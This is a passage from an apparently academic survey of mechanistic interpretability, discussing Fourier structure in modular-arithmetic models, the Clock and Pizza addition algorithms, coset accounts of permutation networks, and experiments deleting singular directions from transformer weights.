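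| Orders tried | One column or singular vector | All 128 columns together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 28% | 2.8% |

Trying a million random orders can thus give a single noise vector a frequency as dominant as the strongest one in the addition embedding with four circles, which had 27%. It can't do this for a whole embedding, because chance patterns in 128 columns rarely line up. Interpreting wavy plots of individual singular vectors therefore requires much more caution than interpreting a sparse spectrum of the full matrix.

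The number of attempts also matters when researchers look for meaning by eye. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, plotted the top principal components of number embeddings and coloured the points by ten properties, including parity, lowest prime factor and number of divisors. They mostly saw no clear structure. If they had run ten independent tests, one per property, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive would have been 40%. A 0.5% rate per test would reduce that chance to about 5%.

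When the bases overlap, simulation is a more accurate way to correct for trying several of them. The researcher shuffles which token each embedding row belongs to, repeats the whole search, and records the best score from any basis. After a thousand shuffles, the real embedding's best score should beat nearly all the recorded ones. This correction works only if the search includes every basis the researcher tried, not just those in the final paper.

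The discrete logarithm needs little correction for searching over bases because it comes from the task. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* points out that multiplication modulo 113 has the same Fourier structure as addition modulo 112, which can be derived from arithmetic without any trained weights. The choice among the 48 primitive roots modulo 113 doesn't add to the search, because switching between them only relabels the frequencies and leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged.

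The two orders can also serve as controls for each other. An addition model's embedding should be sparse in ordinary order and nearly flat in logarithmic order, and a multiplication model's embedding should show the reverse. If both looked sparse in logarithmic order, the method would be at fault.

A model that does two tasks may need two bases at once. *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani) found that models trained on addition and subtraction use the same Fourier spectrum for both, while models trained on addition and multiplication entangle two spectra in the same embedding dimensions. Penalising Fourier strengths during training could separate the two spectra, and it also made models learn up to three times faster. However, a sparse spectrum in a model trained this way is not independent evidence for the basis, because the penalty directly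 rewards sparsity in that basis.

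## One circular embedding, several algorithms

Clean circles in an embedding show how a model represents its inputs, but not how it combines them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers with very similar embeddings and concluded that they add by different methods.

Both models add modulo 59 and have one layer, a width of 128 and four heads. One has ordinary attention, while in the other the researchers fixed every attention weight at the same constant, so its heads add up the vectors of the two numbers. Both learned to add perfectly, and the leading principal components of both embeddings are almost perfect waves.

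### Two ways to add on a circle

A 12-hour clock can illustrate both methods. With 12 at 0°, the number 10 is at $\alpha = 300°$ and 3 is at $\beta = 90°$. The sum of 10 and 3 is 13, or 1 o'clock, which is at 30°.

Zhong and colleagues use the name Clock for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, which multiplies the cosines and sines of the two angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = 0.5 \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87$$

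$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = (-0.87) \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$$

The point (0.87, 0.5) lies on the circle at 30°, which is the right answer.

The other algorithm, Pizza, starts from the midpoint between the two numbers:

$$\tfrac12(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta,\ \sin\alpha + \sin\beta) = \cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\Big)$$

The midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of half the summed angle, or in the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling its angle gives the right answer either way, since 15° and 195° both double to 30° (modulo 360°). All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

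| Sum | Midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 0.26 | 15° | 30° |
| 7 + 6 = 1 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 0.97 | 195° | 30° |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | none | none |

Doubling an angle takes a non-linear step, but absolute values are enough, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. From a midpoint $(x, y)$, the model can compute

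$$u = |x| - |y|, \qquad v = \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt 2}$$

and give the candidate answer at angle $\gamma$ the score $u\cos\gamma + v\sin\gamma$. For 10 + 3, $u$ is 0.183 and $v$ is 0.095. The scores are 0.183 for 12 o'clock, 0.206 for 1 o'clock and 0.174 for 2 o'clock, so the right answer wins, though narrowly.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for all inputs, which doesn't explain how the neurons do it. It proposes that the neurons together approximate an integral. Suppose each neuron responds most strongly to one direction $\varphi$ and the directions cover the circle evenly. For a midpoint at distance $r$ and angle $\theta$,

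$$\int_0^{2\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(r\cos(\theta-\varphi)\big)\cos 2\varphi \; d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\, r\cos 2\theta$$

With enough neurons, the doubling is therefore nearly exact. Zhong and colleagues inspected the weights of one network without attention and found that, for one of its circles, 44 neurons together closely approximated a cosine of the doubled angle.

The distance $r$ carries through to the output, so the logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

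$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) \qquad\quad \text{Pizza: } \Big|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\Big|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$$

Pizza is weakest when the two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, the midpoint for 10 + 4, 11 + 5 and 9 + 3 is the centre of the circle, although the answers differ. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, but some come close. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another.

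### Tests that separate them

Zhong and colleagues measured two properties that don't require reading any weights. One is gradient symmetry, the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, taken over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate answers. Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients are identical and the similarity is 1. For one perfect Clock circle, differentiating the logit gives a similarity of $\cos(\alpha-\beta)$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

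Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. Let $L_{a,b}$ be that logit. The measure is

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of the standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ among pairs with } a-b=d}{\text{standard deviation of } L_{a,b} \text{ over all pairs}}$$

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear step | multiplication | absolute value |
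| Gradient symmetry in the ideal case | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient symmetry, measured | 0.33 (standard attention) | 0.99 (constant attention) |
| Distance irrelevance in the ideal case | undefined | 0 |
| Distance irrelevance, measured | 0.85 (standard attention) | 0.17 (constant attention) |

The constant-attention model is close to an ideal Pizza on both measures. The standard model is harder to classify. Its gradient symmetry is well above zero, so it may not be a pure Clock. Its distance irrelevance is hard to interpret because an ideal Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, which makes the ratio zero divided by zero. In a real Clock, the measure describes only how the remaining variation in those logits is distributed.

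Keeping one circle of the embedding and discarding the rest gives more direct evidence. The constant-attention model then gets 32.8% of sums right and fails at particular values of $a-b$, as Pizza predicts. The standard model's accuracy doesn't depend on $a-b$. With the top three circles, the constant-attention model reaches 91.4% accuracy and the standard model 100%. On each isolated circle of the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

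The Clock and Pizza formulas are so similar that the Clock formula explains $8/\pi^2$, or about 81%, of the variance in the logits of a perfect Pizza, so the 75% figure is not evidence for a partial Clock. In the model that adds modulo 113, the Clock formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits, which is too much for a pure Pizza. But frequencies 14, 41 and 42 reach that model's neurons almost entirely as plain sums, which is how Pizza begins. The model may therefore be a mixture, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that mixtures exist.

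The constant-attention model's embedding contains three main circles and three companions, each at twice the frequency of a main one. Numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle are close together on its companion, so the companions could compensate for Pizza's weakness. But removing all three companions reduces accuracy only to 99.7%, so counting all six circles would overstate how many the model needs for high accuracy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the companions mattered early in training and that weight decay then made them mostly redundant.

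### When each one appears

To study the transition, Zhong and colleagues mixed the learned attention matrix $M$ with a matrix of ones, $J$, in the proportion $r$, which they call the attention rate:

$$M' = r\,M + (1-r)\,J$$

Models with a high attention rate mostly scored as Clocks and those with a low rate as Pizzas, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary moved to higher rates as the models got wider. The researchers also got a Pizza, after several tries, in a model of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, so the architecture makes one algorithm more likely but doesn't determine which one the model learns. Adding an equals sign to the input, as in the model that adds modulo 113, made little difference.

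The embedding is not always circular either. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls circular embeddings a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer models passed their test for circularity. Some embeddings formed a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. However, the test is strict: it checks whether each of the top four principal components is a single wave, so a model with several equally strong circles can fail because its components mix frequencies.

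### What remains of the contrast

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that these are two algorithms. They consider all the neurons that share a frequency and treat their inputs as one point for each pair $(a, b)$. If every neuron receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, the shape formed by these points depends on the phases of the two waves:

- If the two phases are the same in every neuron, the points fill a disc, which is the set of midpoints that Pizza uses.
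- If the phases are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions.

Clock would instead put the points on a circle, because it has already added the angles. The researchers found the same disc in both the Pizza and the Clock models that Zhong and colleagues published. Two principal components explained over 99% of the variance in each. A circle is also two-dimensional, so the explained variance alone doesn't rule out a Clock, but the points fill the disc. In both models, the neurons respond most strongly when $a$ and $b$ are close together on the circle, which was supposed to identify Pizza. In a network that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus.

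They then trained hundreds of networks with each design and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. By one statistical distance, the distributions of these pairs differed by about 0.03 between constant and learned attention, and by at least 0.17 between either of these and the side-by-side design. They conclude that a pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

Their appendix still shows some of the original contrast. On gradient symmetry, the distance between constant and learned attention is 0.78, compared with a maximum of 1.35 between any two designs. They also found that with learned attention, some neurons receive a product of waves in addition to the sum, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. Learned attention evidently does some of the multiplying that Clock requires, but most of the input to the neurons looks like Pizza. Clock and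 Pizza are better understood as ends of a scale than as separate algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the algorithms share a more abstract structure, which they model on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both sets.

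A prime modulus such as 113 has no such sets, because its only factors are 1 and itself. But a neuron that follows a wave is active for numbers that lie close together on the clock with that frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this set of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and the model outputs the candidate that best fits all of them.

They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. If a model picks $m$ frequencies at random, every wrong answer's score trails the right one's by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

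$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$ and a margin of a tenth of the maximum score ($\delta = 0.1$), four frequencies give a probability of at least 50%, and six give at least 90%. This roughly matches the model that adds modulo 113, which uses five frequencies.

Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves left accuracy at 100% across a wide range of training settings, though in later layers of transformers the fits also needed products of waves. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, all designs tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues also found that one-layer networks without a trainable embedding learn all the roughly $n/2$ frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful, for reasons they don't know.

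This account unifies Clock and Pizza by leaving out the step where they differ. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge this, allowing that very different circuits can compute the same features. Their abstract algorithm explains why both methods need several frequencies, but it doesn't predict which sums a model with a single circle will get wrong.

### Multiplying permutations

A similar dispute arose over networks that combine permutations. Each network receives two rearrangements of five items, which have 120 possible orders, and must output the result of applying one after the other. The order matters, so the network has a separate embedding for each input. It has one layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

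Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such a network with representation theory, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each permutation $a$ so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. They proposed three steps:

1. The embeddings supply the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. The logit of a candidate $c$ is the trace of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, the sum of its diagonal entries, which is largest when $c = ab$.

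For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so Clock is a special case.

The embeddings looked like strong evidence. They used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions. Sixteen correspond to the entries of a 4 × 4 matrix from the standard representation, and one records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons' outputs raised the loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing.

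Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no sign that the neurons multiply matrices, except for the single even-or-odd number. Instead, the input to nearly every neuron takes only a few distinct values. Consider a neuron that checks whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when the first permutation moves item 1 to some place $m$ and the second moves whatever is in place $m$ to place 5. The neuron's weights give each place a number:

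| Place $m$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first permutation | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| From the second permutation | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the first permutation moves item 1 to place 2 and the second moves place 2 to place 5, the neuron's input is $2 - 2 = 0$ and it outputs zero. If the second moves place 4 to place 5 instead, the input is $2 + 2 = 4$ and the neuron lowers the score of every answer that moves item 1 to place 5. A partner neuron with the opposite signs does the same when the total is negative. The permutations that move item 1 to place 5 form a coset, and 25 such checks, one for each item and place, identify any permutation.

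The embedding and the logits are not enough to distinguish these two accounts. The trace of a permutation's standard matrix is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. The trace in step 3 is therefore the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ send to the same place, minus one, and the coset checks count these same items. Tables that record where each item goes, with their averages subtracted, span the same 16 dimensions as the entries of the standard matrices. Even a perfect analysis of the embedding's singular values and singular vectors would therefore fit both accounts.

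Stander and colleagues looked for differences inside the network instead. They trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups that could define its cosets. For most neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total, too little to be a chance match from searching so many subgroups. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs had no effect. Replacing every ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss from $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Of the two accounts, only the coset account predicts this improvement, because each neuron then also produces its partner's output.

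### An attempt to settle the dispute

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Each neuron was found to use vectors from a small set that the matrices only rearrange. For permutations of five items, the standard representation has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A neuron's weights have this structure exactly when they fit both the matrix description and the coset description.

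The combined account explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. The smallest set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the other, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons, respectively.

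Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but needs no understanding. A good explanation should allow a shortcut, such as checking one case instead of many similar ones. The programs gave these results for 100 networks:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
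|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |

The 50.4% averages two very different groups of networks. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and zero for about half. Many of the failures had visible causes, such as missing pairs of vectors. The combined account explains only about half of the networks well. The zero for cosets is weaker evidence against that account because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the translation into a program may have been too pessimistic.

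They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that can't fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. Passing those tests therefore doesn't establish that a network uses cosets.

McCracken and colleagues nevertheless favor the coset explanation. They conjecture that networks trained on any operation of this kind (group multiplication) will learn approximate cosets. So far they have tested only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues' work for permutations.

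### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In these disputes, each team proposed one or two explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) instead lists as many explanations as possible for networks small enough to search. The main example network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

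Several combinations of simpler operations give XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A single neuron can also have more than one interpretation. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. With a cutoff at 0.25 it computes "A or B", and with a cutoff at 0.75 it computes "A and B".

Starting from the network, the researchers found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits have an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons, with both algorithms matching the same network. In each match, changing an intermediate value had the same effect on the output in the network as in the algorithm.

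Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, up to about four operations.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, with three neurons each, contain 3,209 circuits that reproduce their part of the computation. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, is a circuit for the whole network, so a larger network can still have many circuits.

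The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which can happen because the network has more neurons than it needs. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so it constrains the intermediate steps much less than addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 inputs.

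Many of the explanations may also share a core. If every working circuit needs the same few directions, a researcher could describe those and ignore the differences. This reply works well for two circuits that differ by one idle neuron, and fairly well for permutations, where the combined account keeps part of both earlier ones. It works less well for the two XOR algorithms, because their intermediate steps differ. A shared core can also be too general to be useful. For example, every working network gives the right answer the highest score.

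Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough for its purpose, such as predicting or controlling the network. By that standard, someone who only wants to know which frequencies an addition model uses can ignore the difference between Clock and Pizza. The difference does matter for predicting the model's mistakes when all but one circle is removed, because only a model using Pizza should fail on numbers that lie nearly opposite each other.

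## Removing singular directions to see whether they matter

Several algorithms can use the same embedding, so a list of large singular values can't identify a model's algorithm. It might still show which directions the model needs. Researchers often assume that the model computes with the directions that have large singular values and that the others are noise. They can test this by deleting directions from a trained model and measuring how its answers change.

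### What deleting a direction changes

The singular value decomposition splits the action of a weight matrix $W$ on a vector $x$ into separate terms:

$$Wx = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x)\,u_i$$

To delete direction $r$, the researcher sets $\sigma_r$ to zero and leaves everything else unchanged. Truncation keeps the $k$ largest singular values and deletes the rest. Selective deletion removes any chosen group of singular values, such as the largest tenth or a random sample of the small ones.

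Truncation changes the matrix's entries as little as possible for a given number of remaining directions. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which *SMoA* (2026) uses in an argument about fine-tuning, the total squared change equals the sum of the squares of the deleted singular values. Engineers call this sum the energy of the deleted directions.

A small change in the entries can still be a large change in behaviour. If $R$ is the set of deleted directions, the average squared change in the matrix's output is

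$$\sum_{r \in R} \sigma_r^2 \times \text{average of } (v_r \cdot x)^2$$

Removing a direction with a singular value of 10 changes the output by only 0.1 if $v_r \cdot x$ is typically 0.01, while removing one with a singular value of 1 changes it by 2 if $v_r \cdot x$ is typically 2. Energy predicts the effect only if the inputs vary about equally in all directions, and even then later layers may dampen some changes and amplify others.

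Truncation is also arbitrary when singular values are nearly equal. With six equal circles, keeping the "top" ten of the 12 directions may remove part of every circle instead of one whole circle. To test whether the modular-addition model depends on its sixth frequency, a researcher should delete that frequency's own plane.

### Simplified models of bracket strings

A truncated model can pass a test on familiar inputs and still be a poor guide to the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two-layer transformers that continue balanced bracket strings. The models have one head per layer and a width of 32. The training set has 200,000 strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The second-layer head finds the last open bracket, as in the models of Sharma and colleagues.

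The researchers simplified this second head in three ways:

- They collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings, decomposed them together and projected every key and query onto the top few singular vectors.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They replaced the attention weights with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the position with the highest score.

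The first two methods depend on the strings used to fit them, while the third uses no data. The researchers measured how often each simplified model made the same prediction as the original. They scored accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners.

| Test strings | Original model's accuracy | Model with few singular directions | Model with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
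| Order of opening and closing brackets seen in training | 100% | Agrees almost always, even with 4 of 32 dimensions | Close to the original |
| New order, up to 32 tokens | Nearly 100% | Agrees less | Close to the original |
| New order, longer strings | Nearly 100% | Agrees less | Close to the original |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Agrees less | Differs, and is slightly more accurate |

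With only four dimensions, the head handles new structures less well than the original does. Someone who tested only the first kind of string would miss this and conclude that four dimensions explain the head. With one-hot attention, the head does better than the original on deep strings, where the original spreads some attention over wrong positions.

A control by Friedman and colleagues suggests that the four-dimensional model already differs from the original on new strings from the training distribution, although they describe the failure as one outside that distribution. The results on these strings were nearly identical to those on long strings with a new order. Almost every fresh string has a new order, because the number of possible orders grows so fast with length. Strings with a familiar order are unusual, since none has more than 30 tokens, so the test that the four-dimensional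 model passed was an easy one.

In the top components, the direction of a key or query encodes bracket depth and its length encodes position. The third component separates odd depths from even ones. This is useful because a bracket and its partner always have an even number of positions between them, but it only halves the candidates. On new structures, the simplified head tends to miss its target by an even number of positions, so the projection keeps the odd-even distinction but loses finer ones.

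The researchers compared the errors that the original model and an eight-dimensional version make on deep strings. At shallow depths, both err by attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, but beyond depth 10 their errors differ. The decomposition used only strings with at most 10 levels, so it may have dropped directions that the model uses only for deeper strings. Including deep strings in the decomposition might help, but researchers would have to know in advance which inputs matter.

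### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment on models that predict the next character of a program. The models have four layers with four heads each and were trained on about 200,000 Java functions. The researchers reduced the dimension of one head's keys and queries at a time, then measured how often the reduced model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

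The largest gap appeared when the researchers kept 16 of one head's 64 dimensions. The model then agreed with the original on 75% of the characters in repeated words (names that had already occurred in the function) in Java, and on as few as 61% in the other languages. The head's attention looks like that of an induction head. Copying names requires telling many of them apart, and the smaller directions evidently help with that. The gaps were also large for closing brackets but small for spaces and Java keywords, which are easier to guess from nearby text.

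The gap didn't appear for Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because the surrounding text in real code also helps predict the right bracket. Models that translate short instructions into commands showed no gap for a verb that appeared only in isolation during training, and a small one for longer sequences. A simplified model can therefore be accurate on some new inputs, but we can't tell which ones from the singular values alone.

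### Small singular values in pretrained models

The remaining evidence comes from larger, pretrained language models, whose circuits researchers understand much less fully. Staats and colleagues, who found outliers at both ends of some spectra, also tested what those parts do. For each weight matrix in Pythia, a language model with 410 million parameters, they ranked the singular values by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

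Deleting the tenth of directions with the largest singular values did the most damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, the damage shrank steadily as the deleted singular values got smaller. In the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a middle tenth.

The shape of the matrices explains part of this. Pythia's attention matrices are square, while its MLP matrices are four times as long in one dimension as in the other. The smallest tenth of the singular values holds less than 0.1% of the energy in a square matrix of pure noise, but about 3% in a noise matrix with a four-to-one ratio. Removing the smallest tenth should therefore take a larger share of the energy from an MLP matrix than from an attention matrix. But shape doesn't explain why the smallest tenth matters more than a middle tenth, which has more energy, so the small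 directions must carry something the model uses.

Staats and colleagues argue that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a specific task. When they deleted the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values before fine-tuning it on yes-or-no questions, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five runs. Accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the smallest tenth after fine-tuning instead.

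This comparison is seriously confounded because fine-tuning can repair the damage from directions removed beforehand, but not from those removed afterwards. The small directions may therefore have mattered all along but been easy to replace. A cleaner experiment would delete the same tenth from the pretrained and the fine-tuned model and train neither one further. The Pythia result also counts against the "mainly after fine-tuning" reading, because that model was not fine-tuned and still depended on its small MLP directions. Staats and colleagues also warn that compressing a language model could undo its safety training. This is plausible, but a test on yes-or-no questions can't establish it.

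One of their smaller experiments shows a limit on what deleting directions can prove. They trained two image classifiers with four hidden layers, one in the ordinary way and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. The ordinary network classified 53.5% of unseen images correctly, and the partly frozen one 46%. They then deleted directions from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the sum of the singular values was gone. The ordinary network still classified 50% correctly, but the partly frozen one did no better than guessing.

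The network needed the directions in the frozen random layers, even though those layers had learned nothing, because the later layers had learned to use their outputs. So if deleting a direction harms the network, the rest of the network depends on that direction, but training may not have stored anything there.

### Equal numbers of directions with unequal energy

In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) deleted directions on a much larger scale. They used a random-matrix threshold to label outlier singular values in each query, key, value and output matrix. They then deleted every outlier in Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. As a control, they deleted randomly chosen directions below the threshold, usually as many as the matrix had outliers.

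The table gives the accuracy before and after on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Guessing scores 0.25 on both. The energy column is calculated from the average energy shares that Dewage and colleagues report for each type of matrix.

| Model | Directions deleted | Number | Share of each matrix's energy | HellaSwag | MMLU |
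|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All outliers, four matrix types | 112,458 | 44–88% | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Random others, four matrix types | 186,273 | 7–11% | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Random others, output matrices | 47,676 | 8% | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Random others, value matrices | 7,013 | 16% | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 |

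Deleting the outliers reduced Mistral to guessing, while the control in the second row did much less harm. The control removed the same number of directions but roughly a tenth as much energy. Deleting most of a matrix is likely to break a model whether or not the deleted part is special, so the comparison doesn't show whether the outliers carry learned structure or large changes just do more damage than small ones. The results also come from different models. Dewage and colleagues deleted all the outliers only from Mistral, and they tested the control on all four matrix types only in the first two versions of LLaMA.

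In LLaMA-2's query matrices, all the directions below the threshold together hold about 12% of the energy, so no selection of them could equal the outliers' 88%. An energy-matched comparison with the random deletion therefore has to delete only enough outliers to remove 7% of the energy.

The label "outlier" is doubtful too. In the average LLaMA-2 query matrix, it applies to 1,519 of 4,096 singular values, more than a third. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise from the median singular value, but their formula gives far too low an estimate for square matrices. With that estimate and the standard formula for the upper edge of the noise, about 31% of the singular values in a square matrix of pure noise would count as outliers, and they would hold about 72% of the energy. The directions removed from Mistral's query and output matrices are better described as the top third of the spectrum.

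The last two rows of the table are the most informative because they come from the same model. Deleting 7,013 directions from the value matrices did far more harm than deleting nearly seven times as many from the output matrices. The smaller deletion removed about twice as much energy, so the number of directions is the wrong measure. Energy may not explain the whole difference either. In LLaMA-3, each value head serves four query heads, so damage to one value head affects all four. The model kept a HellaSwag score of 0.649 while its MMLU score fell to chance, which suggests that it lost something specific. Dewage and colleagues tried only one random selection per setting, so part of the effect could be bad luck. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything below the threshold is noise, which they don't claim.

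### Singular directions as parts of a head

Deleting thousands of directions at once shows whether a region of the spectrum matters, but not what any single direction does. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) treat each singular direction of a head's QK and OV circuits as a separate part that may have its own function. They studied the smallest GPT-2, where each head's QK circuit has 64 directions, and also decomposed the MLP matrices.

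They give every direction $i$ a mask $m_i$ between 0 and 1 that scales its contribution, freeze the model and train only the masks. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$. The second pushes masks towards zero, so that only directions that help reproduce the behaviour remain. In the OV circuits and MLPs, a masked direction is not removed but takes the value it has on a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer.

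| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, masked and full model | Same top prediction as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 8.7% | 0.70 and 0.79 | 77% |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 0.75 and 0.77 | 86% |
| Complete a year later than a given one | 4.8% | not given | 33% |

The pronoun result is good. Agreement on the last task is low, although many different years are correct there. Ahmad and colleagues report that the directions they selected reproduced the predictions much better than the largest directions or random ones did, so size was a poor way to choose which directions to keep.

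Two OV directions from the pronoun task both push the prediction towards words such as "her" and "herself". A direction's activation is the projection of the head's input onto that direction.

| | Layer 11, head 7 | Layer 10, head 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 22.07 | 9.15 |
| Mean activation on "he" prompts | 0.755 | −0.273 |
| Mean activation on "she" prompts | 0.774 | 0.652 |
| Singular value × difference in activation | 0.4 | 8.5 |
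| Learned mask | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

The direction in layer 11 has the larger singular value, but its activation is almost the same on both kinds of prompt, so it can't help the model choose between "he" and "she". It still adds a push of about 17 (22.07 × 0.76) towards feminine words on every prompt. Its mask can fall to zero because the altered prompt supplies nearly the same value, so a mask near zero doesn't mean the direction has no effect. Deleting the direction outright would remove the push and might well change the predictions.

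To test the directions that survived, the researchers replaced the gender directions' activations with their averages from prompts of the other gender, and added the change to the final residual stream. On "he" prompts, the average lead of "he" over "she" went from +2.53 to −1.10, and 83.5% of the "he" predictions became "she". On "she" prompts, the average lead of "she" over "he" only fell from +2.84 to +1.01, and 4.7% of the predictions flipped.

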